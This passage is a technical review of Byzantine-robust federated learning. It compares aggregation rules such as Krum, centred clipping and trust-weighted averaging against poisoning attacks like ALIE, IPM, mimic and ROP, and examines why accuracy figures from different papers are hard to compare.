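The paper tests this on MNIST with ten workers, each holding one digit. One worker flips its labels and, as in the earlier experiments, holds the only images of its digit. Averaging performs well on both networks tested, but five robust rules do much worse on the fan-shaped graph than on the other network and fall behind averaging there.

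### When the assumption is justified

Peng and colleagues give spam detection in a secure email system as an example, and their 2026 paper adds content moderation on social media. In both cases, ordinary users supply labels but do not write the training software. *Back to the Drawing Board* had already found averaging robust in production systems, though with fewer than 0.1% of workers poisoned.

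The assumption can easily fail in the spam example, because a spammer can send messages of its own choosing to the accounts it controls and then mislabel them, controlling the inputs as well as the labels. Averaging can still have a guarantee in this case if the inputs have a limited range, because it only needs a limit on $A$. For logistic regression, the bound from Peng and colleagues holds for any images whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. But the bound may be loose. An all-white MNIST image has a length of 28, about three times that of a typical digit, so $A$ could be well above $\xi$.

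The operator also needs good reason to believe that attackers can't modify the program that computes and sends the updates, for example because it runs on hardware the operator controls. The server can't confirm this from the updates alone. If even one worker can replace the program, plain averaging gives no protection. The standard label-sorted test lets attackers do this, so a good result for averaging under label flipping doesn't show that it would work in that test.

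## Do momentum, clipping or trusted server data help?

If attackers can replace the program that sends the updates, plain averaging gives no protection, and on label-sorted data the median and Krum discard much of what honest workers send. Momentum, clipping and trusted data on the server avoid some of this loss. Momentum steadies each honest worker's updates, and clipping shortens extreme updates instead of rejecting them. Of the three, only trusted data can show the server whether an unusual worker is corrupted or holds a rare class, and only for the classes in that data.

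### What momentum can remove

With worker momentum, each worker sends a running average of its gradients. This acts much like a larger batch, so it reduces sampling noise but not heterogeneity. Karimireddy and colleagues describe it as averaging over about $1/(1-\beta)$ batches, which is ten at $\beta=0.9$. In the earlier example with $\sigma^2=16$, $G^2=4$ and one image per batch, momentum with $\beta=0.9$ lowers the bound on the honest updates' average squared distance from the honest mean gradient from 20 to about 4.8, if the model changes slowly. The double momentum of Li and colleagues lowers it to about 4.4, close to the limit of 4 that heterogeneity sets.

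Momentum has a cost, because older gradients belong to older weights. Li and colleagues therefore also propose a version with *variance reduction*, which corrects the running average for the model's latest move:

$$v_i^t = g_i(w_t) + \beta\,\bigl(v_i^{t-1} - g_i(w_{t-1})\bigr).$$

The worker computes both gradients on the same new batch, so much of the batch noise cancels in their difference. It then averages $v_i$ a second time before sending a compressed version. Li and colleagues prove that the number of rounds needed to reach a gradient of length $\varepsilon$ grows as $1/\varepsilon^3$ with variance reduction and as $1/\varepsilon^4$ without it. Halving $\varepsilon$ takes 8 times as many rounds instead of 16. Heterogeneity still leaves both versions with a minimum error proportional to $\kappa G^2$.

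*Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2022) shows the limit in practice by training on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, five of them Byzantine, at different values of $\beta$. The table gives test accuracy (%) under ALIE, the attack that momentum should weaken most because its corrupted updates stay within the spread of the honest ones.

| Rule | Split | β = 0 | β = 0.9 | β = 0.99 |
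|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric median | IID | 31.9 | 32.3 | 72.3 |
| | Dirichlet, α = 1 | 29.9 | 32.9 | 37.2 |
| Trimmed mean | IID | 49.6 | 71.8 | 82.9 |
| | Dirichlet, α = 1 | 46.2 | 43.1 | 56.0 |
| Centred clipping, τ = 1 | IID | 36.9 | 80.1 | 84.6 |
| | Dirichlet, α = 1 | 38.9 | 60.5 | 60.8 |

Raising $\beta$ from 0 to 0.99 added 33 to 48 points on IID data, but only 7 to 22 on the uneven split. That split is mild, with roughly a tenth of the disagreement found when the data is fully sorted by label. On label-sorted MNIST, Karimireddy and colleagues also found that momentum alone was not enough against ALIE and IPM.

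### Momentum at the workers or at the server

The server can also apply momentum to the output of the aggregation rule. Özfatura and colleagues cite earlier work that found this less useful against Byzantine workers than applying momentum at the workers. When the data is split unevenly across workers, server momentum can be the more useful of the two.

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum*, propose a server-side method called Byrd-NAFL. Workers send ordinary gradients, and the server aggregates them into $F_t$ with a robust rule, usually Krum. It then updates

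$$z_{t+1}=\beta z_t+F_t,\qquad w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\,(\beta z_{t+1}+F_t).$$

The vector $z$ accumulates past aggregates. *Heavy-ball* momentum is simpler and would move the model along $z_{t+1}$ alone. Workers don't need to store anything from earlier rounds, which suits devices that connect only occasionally.

The main test on unevenly split images used CIFAR-10, 40 workers and a Dirichlet split with $\alpha=0.5$. The table gives differences in accuracy in percentage points, taken from a 2026 revision of the paper. Its first row compares the same variant of heavy-ball momentum applied at the server and at the workers.

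| Attack and comparison | 20% Byzantine | 30% Byzantine |
|---|---|---|
| Sign flipping, server over workers | 5.9 | 6.7 |
| Sign flipping, Byrd-NAFL over the next best method | 5.3 | 0.7 |
| Mimic, Byrd-NAFL over the next best method | 13.8 | 10.2 |

On IID CIFAR-10, by contrast, the worker-side methods were more resilient than server-side heavy-ball momentum. Results on MNIST show that resilience doesn't depend only on whether momentum is applied at the workers or the server. With 500 workers and a split at $\alpha=0.1$, two worker-side methods lost a lot of accuracy under the mimic attack, yet one of them beat Byrd-NAFL under sign flipping when 30% of workers were Byzantine. When 40% were Byzantine, server-side heavy-ball momentum dropped sharply under sign flipping, while a variant of it beat Byrd-NAFL under mimic.

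Xu and colleagues attribute the weakness of worker momentum to momentum vectors drifting apart when the workers' data differs. Averaging over time can't by itself increase the distance between workers' vectors, because the average squared distance between running averages never exceeds the corresponding average of past squared distances. But honest workers' gradients usually get closer together as the model learns, and a running average still includes older gradients, which were further apart.

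Krum may add to the problem because worker momentum makes the updates change slowly. Krum may then select the same worker for many rounds, and the model learns mostly that worker's classes. When workers send raw gradients instead, batch noise can change which worker Krum selects from one round to the next. Server momentum at $\beta=0.95$ then combines the updates selected over about 20 rounds, so the model learns from several workers' classes. The published comparisons don't test this explanation.

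Server momentum can't correct a bad aggregate, though. Xu and colleagues' bound contains a term of $2\kappa(\sigma^2+G^2)$ that no choice of step size or momentum removes. In another MNIST test, the accuracy of Byrd-NAFL with Krum collapsed under ALIE. Under IPM, it stayed at chance level for about 700 steps and then reached only about 85%. Of the rules they paired with Byrd-NAFL in this test, only centred clipping reached high accuracy under all of ALIE, IPM, Min-Max and Min-Sum.

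### Centred clipping

*Centred clipping* starts from a reference point $v$, a guess at the honest mean. The server measures how far each update lies from $v$, shortens any distance greater than a radius $\tau$ to exactly $\tau$, and averages:

$$F = v+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (x^i-v)\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{\tau}{\lVert x^i-v\rVert}\right).$$

The usual reference point is the previous round's aggregate. For the same five numbers, 1, 5, 6, 8 and −70, with $v=4$ and $\tau=3$, the differences from $v$ are −3, 1, 2, 4 and −74. Clipping changes these to −3, 1, 2, 3 and −3. They sum to zero, so the server returns 4, close to the honest mean of 5.

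The rule still uses every update, including those from honest workers with rare classes, which explains much of its success on data sorted by label. Under the mimic attack on label-sorted MNIST, its accuracy was 91.53%, compared with 37.33% for Krum.

But plain averaging did slightly better still, so that result is weak evidence that clipping works as a defence. Karimireddy and colleagues set $\tau=10/(1-\beta)$, which is 10 without momentum. If the honest updates stayed within 10 of the reference point, their copies did too, so the server clipped nothing and centred clipping was the same as plain averaging. Its results under attacks that send false vectors are better evidence of protection. Karimireddy and colleagues recommend the rule for practical use after testing it with bucketing and momentum against five attacks. Their proof for clipping without bucketing covers at most 10% Byzantine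 workers, while the experiments had 20%.

### Setting the radius

The server has to choose $\tau$ without knowing how far apart the honest updates are. The example with one pixel per class shows what can go wrong. At the start of training, each of the 20 honest gradients has length 0.95 and their mean has length 0.3. Suppose that the reference point is zero and $\tau=0.95$, so the server clips no honest gradient. Five Byzantine workers send vectors of length 0.95 that point against the honest mean. Along the honest mean, the server's output is

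$$\frac{20\times0.3-5\times0.95}{25}=0.05.$$

The model moves in the right direction at a sixth of the correct speed. As it learns, the honest gradients become shorter, but the attackers can keep sending vectors of length 0.95. The honest and malicious vectors cancel when each honest gradient has length 0.75, and training stops. The model then gives the true digit a probability of 29% and each other digit about 8%, so it still classifies every image correctly. With $\tau=1.2$ the vectors cancel from the start, and the model learns nothing.

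A radius can also be too small. Özfatura and colleagues found that with $\tau=0.1$ and $\beta=0.99$, centred clipping did not perform well on MNIST split at $\alpha=1$ even when every worker was honest. They note that this contradicts an earlier claim that the rule is equally robust for all radii. In their experiments, training was more prone to diverge at $\tau\ge10$, the range that Karimireddy and colleagues used, so a radius that works in one experiment may not work in another.

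Xu and colleagues show that clipping with a fixed radius $\tau$ also has no finite robustness coefficient $\kappa$. Suppose 20 honest workers send 0 and five Byzantine workers send $\tau/2$, with the reference at 0. All updates are within the radius, so the server clips nothing and returns their average, $\tau/10$. The honest updates are identical, so any finite $\kappa$ would require the output to be 0.

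*Adaptive clipping* avoids this by setting the radius from the updates themselves. Karimireddy and colleagues called how to set the radius automatically an important open question. A simple version uses the median distance from the reference point. In the last example this distance is 0, so the server correctly returns 0. In the example with one pixel per class, the median distance equals the length of the honest gradients, so the limit on the attackers' updates shrinks as those gradients do. The attack that stalled training at 29% then only slows it. With seven attackers instead of five, their combined pull would exceed that of the 20 honest workers and the model would move backwards.

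Even five attackers can defeat clipping by targeting one digit. If they all send the gradient for sevens with its sign reversed, their updates are as long as honest ones and outweigh those of the two honest workers that hold sevens, so the model unlearns sevens. No clipping radius prevents this, because clipping scales all vectors of the same length equally.

### An attack on the reference point

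Özfatura and colleagues designed an attack specifically against centred clipping. Older attacks build false updates from the current honest mean, whereas the server measures distances from the previous aggregate. When a false update is too far from the previous aggregate, clipping shortens the whole difference between the two. Part of that difference points towards the honest mean, so even the false update helps move the aggregate in that direction.

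Their attack, *relocated orthogonal perturbation* (ROP), starts from the server's reference point instead. The attacker picks a direction at right angles to a mixture of 90% previous aggregate and 10% current honest mean, and sends the previous aggregate plus a vector of length 1 in that direction.

Suppose the reference point and the honest mean are both (1, 0), every honest update is within 1 of that point, and the clipping radius is $\tau=1$. If five of 25 workers send (1, 1), the server clips nothing and returns (1, 0.2). This still has a positive inner product with the honest mean, so one step does little harm. Repeating the attack does more harm because the next round starts from a reference point already shifted in the attackers' direction.

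Momentum makes the repetition easier because it keeps the reference point steady. Özfatura and colleagues observed a similar effect with ALIE on IID CIFAR-10, where the cosine between ALIE's shifts in successive rounds was 0.94 without momentum and 0.999 at $\beta=0.99$. When they made ALIE alternate the sign of its shift, the model trained normally.

The table gives test accuracy (%) from the 2022 results on CIFAR-10, with a Dirichlet split at $\alpha=1$, momentum of 0.9 and five Byzantine workers out of 25.

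| Rule | ROP | ALIE | IPM | Label flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred clipping, τ = 0.1 | 23.2 | 47.5 | 66.0 | 72.3 |
| Centred clipping, τ = 1 | 23.6 | 60.5 | 84.5 | 85.0 |
| Geometric median | 34.4 | 32.9 | 67.9 | 84.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 53.9 | 43.1 | 76.5 | 74.3 |

Centred clipping with $\tau=1$ is the best of these rules against IPM and label flipping, but under ROP its accuracy falls 30 points below that of the trimmed mean. In a test with the same split and momentum, the better clipping rule reached 81.5% accuracy with one ROP attacker out of 25 workers, 63.0% with two and 43.8% with three. ROP did much less damage on MNIST, where clipping with $\tau=1$ and momentum kept accuracy at 95% or higher.

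Özfatura and colleagues assume an omniscient attacker, but ROP remained quite effective when they built its direction from the previous aggregate alone. This version needs only the server's broadcasts and the step size, so hiding the honest data would not stop it.

The proposed remedy makes the reference point harder to predict. The server sorts the workers by the cosine between their updates and the reference point, then forms small groups that each mix similar and dissimilar workers. It clips the groups' averages one after another and moves the reference point after each. On CIFAR-10 with momentum of 0.9, this method brought accuracy close to the level without an attack. Several Byzantine workers can still end up in one group, particularly under ALIE, and the server still has to choose $\tau$.

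### Comparing updates with trusted data

The proof of the floor on accuracy does not apply when the server has some reliable images. The server can then compute its own gradient $g_0$ and compare the workers' updates with it. FLTrust, a 2021 defence, relies on such data. Özfatura and colleagues object that privacy concerns prevent many federated systems from putting part of the dataset on the server.

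A simple rule of this type gives worker $i$ the weight

$$c_i=\max\bigl(0,\cos(g_i,g_0)\bigr),$$

rescales every update to the length of $g_0$, and takes the weighted average. An update that points away from $g_0$ gets no weight, so a reversed gradient has no effect. The output never points against $g_0$ either, so a small enough step does not raise the loss on the trusted images.

The rule gives honest workers less weight when each holds only one class. In the example with one pixel per class, suppose the trusted images cover all ten digits equally. The cosine between $g_0$ and each honest gradient is only 0.32, because each worker holds just one of the ten digits. A Byzantine worker can send $g_0$ with only the part for sevens reversed. Its cosine is 0.8, so the server gives it more weight than any honest worker. Five such attackers outweigh the two workers that hold sevens, and the model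 begins to unlearn sevens.

Here the trusted images eventually correct the error. As the model learns the other nine digits, their gradients shrink and the sevens make up more of $g_0$. Once the sevens' gradient is about twice as long as that of any other digit, the attackers' cosine has fallen to 0.4 and the two honest workers offset all five attackers. From then on, the model improves on sevens along with the other digits. The trusted data therefore adds protection against an attack on one digit, which clipping did not stop.

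If the trusted data contains no sevens, this correction never happens. In the example, an honest gradient for sevens is then at right angles to $g_0$ and gets a weight of zero in every round. The problem is worse with real digits because they share pixels. For logistic regression at the start of training, gradients for different digits are at least 90 degrees apart, so the update of a worker with only sevens can point away from the server's gradient. The server then gives this update no weight, although it is the most useful one in the round.

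An honest worker can point away from $g_0$ even when the trusted data includes its class. Suppose every image has a single lit pixel, the same one for all digits, with brightness 0.5 for ones and 1 for the rest. At the start of training, the inner product between the gradient for ones and the average over all ten digits is

$$\frac{0.9\times0.25-9\times0.1\times0.5}{10}=-0.0225.$$

The server therefore ignores workers with ones because the brighter digits dominate its own gradient.

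A small random sample usually includes all ten digits if they are equally common. With 20 images, the chance of missing any particular digit is 12%, and with 100 it is about 3 in 100,000. But in the imbalanced version of MNIST, where the largest class has 500 times as many images as the smallest, a random sample of 100 would miss the smallest class about 90% of the time. An operator could deliberately collect images of each class, but would have to know in advance which classes the workers hold.

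### Learning a weight for each worker

Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, try to judge workers without trusted data. Their method, FedLAW, treats the workers' weights in the average as quantities to learn alongside the model. It minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^n a_i f_i(w),$$

where $f_i$ is worker $i$'s loss and $a_i$ its aggregation weight. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1. No weight may exceed a cap $t$, and at most $s$ of them may be above zero.

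Each update of the model takes two exchanges with the workers:

1. The workers send their gradients $g_i$, and the server uses the old aggregation weights to compute a trial model.
2. The workers send their loss $f_i'$ and gradient at the trial model.
3. The server changes each weight to $a_i+\rho\,(\eta\,\langle g_i,\bar g'\rangle-f_i')$, where $\bar g'$ is the weighted mean of the new gradients, $\eta$ the model's step size and $\rho$ the step size for the weights.
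4. It keeps the $s$ largest weights, adjusts them to satisfy the limits, and uses them to take the actual step from the original model.

The server needs no images, but it has to set $s$ and $t$. If it sets $s=n-f$ and $t=1/(n-f)$, it excludes exactly $f$ workers and weights the others equally, so it needs to know the number of attackers. A higher cap $t$ allows unequal weights. Parsa and colleagues argue that unequal weights matter on uneven data, because removing suspected attackers can leave some labels under-represented. They also argue that faster progress per update can make up for the second exchange.

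They prove convergence to the neighbourhood of an optimum under attack, and report better results than other defences, especially on very uneven data with many attackers. In an MNIST run with ten workers, the weights of workers that sent inverted gradients stayed low, while those of honest workers soon stabilised. An inverted gradient is an easy case for the formula because it has a negative inner product with the honest mean.

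A copied gradient is much harder to defend against. Suppose that, in the example with one pixel per class, five Byzantine workers copy a worker with sevens, and all 25 workers start with equal weights. The sevens' gradient then makes up 28% of the weighted mean, and each other digit's makes up 8%. The inner product in step 3 is 3.5 times as large for workers that send the sevens' gradient, and their loss falls furthest at the trial model. Both terms raise their weights relative to the others'. With $s=20$, the server must set five weights to zero, and all five belong to honest workers with other digits. If $t=1/20$, the sevens then have 35% of the total weight, compared with 28% under plain averaging.

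If the server drops both workers that hold some other digit, the model stops learning that digit. Those workers' losses stay high while the others' fall, so the server excludes them again when it next updates the workers' weights. Excluding them improves the objective, because nine digits are easier to tell apart than ten. Attackers can also raise their own weights by reporting a falsely low loss, which the server can't check.

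Other methods, such as the truncated-quadratic rule, compute the weights from distances alone. This rule removes updates beyond a cut-off distance from the current estimate. In the example with one pixel per class, if the estimate is already the honest mean, each honest gradient is 0.9 away from it, while a false update equal to the reversed mean is only 0.6 away, so any cut-off that keeps the honest workers also keeps the attackers. The rule did well under IPM against a much longer false update, −7 times the honest mean. That update would be 2.4 away in the example, where a cut-off easily removes it. The result therefore gives little reason to expect the same accuracy against a shorter false update on fully sorted data.

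## How should accuracy figures from these experiments be compared?

Accuracy figures depend on the experimental setup as well as the defence and the attack, and the setup can matter more than the choice of defence. On MNIST, Krum under the mimic attack scored 37.33% in the experiments of Karimireddy and colleagues and 86.78% in *Fixing by Mixing*, from Allouah and colleagues. The two papers divided the data differently, trained for different lengths of time and scored the runs differently.

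### Who receives the data

If ten workers each hold images of a different class and two of the workers are Byzantine, the honest workers have images of only eight of the ten classes. Even a perfect defence could then not exceed 80% accuracy on a balanced test set.

A defence that scores 78% in this test is therefore close to the best possible score, although it looks poor compared with the roughly 98% that averaging reaches when all ten workers are honest. If the experimenter divides the same sorted images among only the eight honest workers, each gets one and a quarter classes and the highest possible accuracy returns to 100%.

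The ceiling can also vary from run to run. In the extreme split of Cambus and colleagues, each of ten workers gets two of 20 sorted parts, so about two workers hold each class. If two randomly chosen workers were Byzantine, the probability that they were the only holders of a particular class would be 1/45. With ten classes, a whole class would be lost in about one split in five. An average over three runs could easily miss this effect or exaggerate it. *FedGreed* (2025) uses ten workers with uneven data and draws new attackers for each of its three runs, so differences between runs may partly reflect whose data the attackers held.

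The problem nearly disappears when many workers share each class. Parsa and colleagues spread their data over 200 workers in ten groups, with each group holding mostly one class. If 80 randomly chosen workers are malicious, the honest ones still hold about 60% of the images of each class.

Experimenters who give data only to honest workers still have to decide whether to increase the number of attackers by adding workers or by replacing honest ones. *Projected Penalty-Gradient Tracking for Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning* (2026) adds two Byzantine workers to ten honest ones without changing the honest workers' data, so any fall in accuracy comes from the attackers' messages or the server's response to them. Allouah and colleagues instead keep the total number of workers at 17. When they raise the number of attackers from four to eight, the number of honest workers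 falls from 13 to nine, and the split of the data changes too.

### Similar names for different tests

Words such as "extreme" and "high" mean different splits in different papers. Allouah and colleagues call a Dirichlet split at $\alpha=0.1$ extreme, while Erbani and colleagues call $\alpha=0.3$ high. By the earlier calculation from class shares, these splits produce about 50% and 25% of the disagreement that occurs when each worker holds a single class. Parsa and colleagues also call their split high, but it sends 90% of each class to its own group and produces about 79%.

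Experiments with the same $\alpha$ can use different procedures to split the data. Some experimenters draw each worker's mix of classes, while others draw how each class is divided among the workers. The second method can leave workers with very different amounts of data. The 2026 paper on penalty gradients redraws any split that gives a worker fewer than 100 examples, which removes some of the most uneven splits.

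Experiments that use the same named attack may also run it at different strengths. Karimireddy and colleagues fix the strength of IPM and ALIE in advance, whereas Allouah and colleagues search for a damaging strength. A search can still fail to find one if it targets only part of the defence. Egger, Bakshi and Bitar (2025) measured this in *Byzantine-Resilient Zero-Order Optimization for Communication-Efficient Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, using logistic regression on MNIST with 40 workers and ten attackers. They tested defences that apply nearest-neighbour mixing before a rule such as Krum. The table gives accuracy (%) under IPM.

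| Rule after mixing | IPM tuned to the rule alone | IPM tuned to mixing and rule |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 73.0 | 50.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 76.8 | 58.5 |

The better-tuned attack also changes the paper's main comparison. Egger and colleagues propose CYBER-0, in which workers send a few numbers describing how their loss changes along random directions, instead of whole gradients. With a trimmed mean and no mixing, CYBER-0's lowest accuracy under any attack was 69.9%, more than 11 points above the 58.5% of the best gradient-based defence. Without the attacks tuned to mixing, that defence's lowest accuracy would have been 67.3%, and CYBER-0's lead would have been less than three points.

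### What the server knows

Some defences need the number of attackers, $f$, as a setting. Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, list Krum, Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean and DnC among these. Nearest-neighbour mixing also needs $f$, because it replaces each update with the average of the $n-f$ updates nearest to it, including itself. The median and centred clipping do not need $f$.

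A real server may have to guess $f$, and its guess affects the result even when there is no attacker. In the earlier example with sevens, the correct value for the identifying pixel is −0.09. A trimmed mean set for one attacker returns −0.05, and one set for two attackers returns 0.

Tuning can also give a defence information that the server would not have. Yue and colleagues study a server that knows neither the attack nor the number of attackers, but they try several parameter values for each defence and report the one with the highest test accuracy. A server in their scenario could not choose that value without labelled data. The procedure also favours defences with more parameters to tune. Karimireddy and colleagues use one formula for the clipping radius under every attack, which is a harder test for clipping but closer to what a server could do.

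### Turning a run into one number

Suppose a model's accuracy at four evenly spaced checkpoints is 50%, 90%, 70% and 30%. Its best accuracy is 90%, its average over training is 60% and its final accuracy is 30%. All three scores appear in this literature. Allouah and colleagues report accuracy at the best step, and Erbani and colleagues report the average over training. Karimireddy and colleagues average the last 150 steps, which is close to a final score.

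Accuracy at the best step is the most lenient of these scores, because a model that learns well and then collapses is still scored at its peak. Fluctuation also raises this score. If accuracy varied around a constant mean with a standard deviation of five points, the best of 16 independent evaluations would be about nine points above the mean. The server could not reliably stop at the best step without labelled test images. Averaging accuracy over training is biased against a defence that learns slowly, even if its final model is good.

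Training length affects all of these scores. Stopping early favours defences that learn quickly, while a long run gives the effects of a small but consistent attack more time to accumulate. Counting rounds can also hide differences in communication. FedLAW, for example, needs two exchanges with the workers each time it updates the model. The 2026 paper on penalty gradients therefore reports accuracy both after a fixed number of time slots and for the last model before the average upload per honest worker exceeds 1, 4 or 8 MiB.

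### Krum under mimic: 37% or 87%?

The two results for Krum come from the following set-ups. Both papers used convolutional networks and gave the data only to honest workers.

| | Karimireddy and colleagues | Allouah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of Krum under mimic | 37.33 ± 6.78% | 86.78 ± 7.04% |
| Split | sorted by label | Dirichlet, α = 0.1 |
| Byzantine workers | 5 of 25 | 4 of 17 |
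| Training steps | 600 | 800 |
| Step size | 0.01 | 0.75 at first, then smaller |
| Images per worker in a batch | 32 | 25 |
| Worker momentum | none | 0.9 |
| Score | mean of the last 150 steps | best step |
| Runs | 3 | 5 |

The 49-point gap is much larger than the variation between runs, so the set-ups do lead to different results. The milder split, longer training and more generous score should all raise the second figure, while the slightly larger share of attackers should lower it. Momentum could raise or lower it, since it reduces noise but may also keep Krum selecting the same worker for longer.

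The step size may matter as well. In the first set-up, plain averaging reached only 93.20% on shuffled data, where copying an honest worker does little harm. In the second, averaging without attackers reached 98.03%, so the first models had probably not finished learning. A similar shortfall for Krum would explain about five of the 49 points, though Krum may lose more because it learns from one worker at a time.

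The coordinate-wise median scored 64% in both papers, while Krum scored 27 points below it in the first and 23 points above it in the second. The second test was therefore not simply easier, and no single correction for difficulty would make the two tables agree, because the order of the rules changed.

Comparisons within each paper are safer than comparisons between them. On label-sorted data with the first set-up, Krum did far worse under mimic than plain averaging. With the second set-up, Krum withstood mimic much better than it withstood ALIE, which reduced its accuracy to 10.19%. The two papers together do not show that momentum protects Krum from mimic, or that a Dirichlet split makes mimic harmless. Testing either claim would take an experiment that changed one row of the table at a time.

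### Worst-case accuracy

Krum's 86.78% accuracy would mislead anyone choosing a defence, because an attacker could use ALIE instead. Allouah and colleagues therefore also report each defence's lowest accuracy across their five attacks, which they consider critical for judging it. Their geometric median results, on the same split and with the same four attackers, show how much using the lowest accuracy can change a comparison.

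| Version of the geometric median | Mimic | Mean of five attacks | Worst of five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 96.9% | 81.3% | 57.9% |
| With bucketing | 97.7% | 74.0% | 39.8% |
| With nearest-neighbour mixing | 97.2% | 86.9% | 75.3% |

Under the mimic attack, the three versions score within a point of one another, with bucketing highest, but in the worst case they are 35 points apart. The mean is less reliable than the minimum because it depends on how many weak attacks the experimenter includes. Adding several mild kinds of label flipping would raise most defences' means but could not raise any defence's minimum.

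Adding attacks to an experiment can lower the minimum but never raise it, so a worst case over two attacks in one paper is not comparable with a worst case over five in another. The minimum also doesn't guarantee accuracy under attacks that weren't tested. Yue and colleagues built a defence that chooses among six rules in every round, using 100 labelled images on the server, and found that it avoided the severe failures of the individual rules. They then designed a new attack that cut accuracy by a further 8 to 10% compared with the older attacks. A table of accuracy under each attack is still useful beside the minimum, since an operator who mainly expects mislabelled data would care most about label flipping.

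A worst-case figure also needs a no-attack baseline on the same partition. Plain averaging over the honest workers alone gives the accuracy a perfect defence could reach, after any loss from missing classes. Running each defence on those same honest workers shows how much accuracy it loses to uneven data. In that second run, the server should keep the value of $f$ it uses under attack, because a trimmed mean with $f = 0$ is just the plain average.

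*FedGreed* reports a no-attack result for each defence it tests. The main MNIST table from Allouah and colleagues gives one only for plain averaging (98.03%), so it doesn't show how much of the gap between that figure and Krum's 10.19% under ALIE would remain without an attack.

### What ByzFL standardises

González and colleagues published their ByzFL library in 2025 because most earlier results came from custom code with different assumptions and metrics. One configuration file sets the whole experiment, including the number of workers, the data split, the attacks, the defence and the training schedule, so others can rerun it or change a single line. The library divides the data among honest workers only and lets the experimenter vary the number of attackers separately.

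ByzFL also includes versions of ALIE and IPM that try a range of attack strengths on the current updates and keep the one that moves the server's output furthest from the honest mean. This is a better test than a fixed strength, but as the earlier examples showed, the largest shift in one round may not do the most harm to the trained model.

For each attack, the library records the best accuracy during training. As standard, it then reports the lowest of these values as the worst case. Because each attack's score comes from its best checkpoint, a defence that peaked at 90% under every attack and then collapsed would still score 90%.

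Two ByzFL results are comparable only if their configuration files match, because the user chooses the attacks, the split, the training length and the defence's parameters. The sample configuration in the ByzFL paper tests only sign flipping and the ordinary version of ALIE, on splits that assign at least a third of the images at random. A worst case from that configuration would be much less demanding than one from tuned attacks on fully sorted data. The paper does not list Mimic among the attacks, so a user who wants to test copying may have to add it.

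### Choosing some workers in each round

When a server picks a random subset of workers each round, as real systems often do, the share of attackers in that subset varies. Suppose five of 25 workers are Byzantine and the server picks ten per round. In about 0.5% of rounds, it picks all five attackers, who then make up half of the group. The chance of this happening at least once in 600 rounds is 94%. One such round could ruin the model if the aggregation rule does not limit the length of its output.

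Honest data also goes missing when only some workers take part in a round. If two honest workers hold each digit, both holders of any given digit are absent in 35% of rounds, so a round lacks three or four of the ten digits on average. Experiments with full participation do not test a defence against either problem.

ByzFL can select a fraction of the workers, and its sample file sets this to 60%, but González and colleagues do not compare different fractions. Yue and colleagues used all 30 workers in every round, so their results apply more directly to a group of hospitals, which can all take part each time, than to millions of phones.

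*ProDiGy* reports that multiple local steps seemed to improve both accuracy and robustness on IID CIFAR-10 with three of ten workers Byzantine. This fits the theory that local steps reduce sampling noise. On non-IID data, where heterogeneity remains, the worst-case accuracy of the defences that the paper compared with its own was often about 10%, no better than random guessing.

Egger and colleagues varied the number of local steps per round while keeping the total number of steps fixed. Accuracy stayed similar over much of the range but fell when workers took many local steps per round and communicated with the server only a few times. If the experiment had fixed the number of rounds instead, the accuracy figures would have mixed this effect with the benefit of extra computation.

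### Larger models and harder datasets

Egger and colleagues also fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a pretrained language model, with 12 workers, three of them Byzantine. They split the data using a Dirichlet distribution with $\alpha=1$ and used CYBER-0 with a trimmed mean as the defence. The table gives the best accuracy during training, averaged over three runs.

| Task | No attack | Worst of four attacks |
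|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 92.9% | 91.6% |
| Logical relation between two sentences (SNLI) | 84.3% | 76.1% |
| Topic of a question (TREC) | 94.7% | 87.7% |

Accuracy losses of one to eight points are encouraging, but they were measured on a pretrained model, which already represents language well before the workers send anything. An attacker therefore has less to disrupt than when a network starts from random weights. Small differences in these results are also unreliable, because accuracy on the sentiment task was slightly higher under ALIE, at 93.3%, than without an attack.

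Two experiments with the same percentage of attackers are not necessarily comparable, because the total number of workers also matters. In further sentiment tests under IPM at $\alpha=0.1$, with a quarter of the workers Byzantine, robustness improved as the total number of workers grew.

In 2024, Yue and colleagues trained a vision transformer, a newer type of image model, on CIFAR-10. They also ran tests on Fashion-MNIST and a dataset of smartphone movements naturally divided among 30 people. No rule was best in every test. Their hybrid defence often selected centred clipping for the two image datasets and Krum for the movement data. But centred clipping alone did badly under IPM on all three datasets, so a rule that works well in some rounds may still fail if the server uses it in every round.

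MNIST is a poor guide to such differences because it is easy. Even logistic regression reaches 91% accuracy on it without attackers. A defence can discard most of the honest workers' information and still score well if that information is redundant, as probably happened with Krum on shuffled data under the mimic attack.

Researchers also tend to make the other conditions milder when they move to harder data. Allouah and colleagues tested $\alpha=0.1$ on MNIST but only $\alpha=1$ and $\alpha=10$ on CIFAR-10, which they describe as considerably more challenging. They also reduced the number of attackers from 4–8 to 2–4. The geometric median and the coordinate-wise median with bucketing still ended near 10% accuracy at $\alpha=1$ under ALIE, with two attackers among 17 workers. Neither the RoBERTa test nor the vision-transformer test used fully label-sorted data, so high accuracy on label-sorted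 MNIST is weak evidence of how a defence would perform with large models under the same split.
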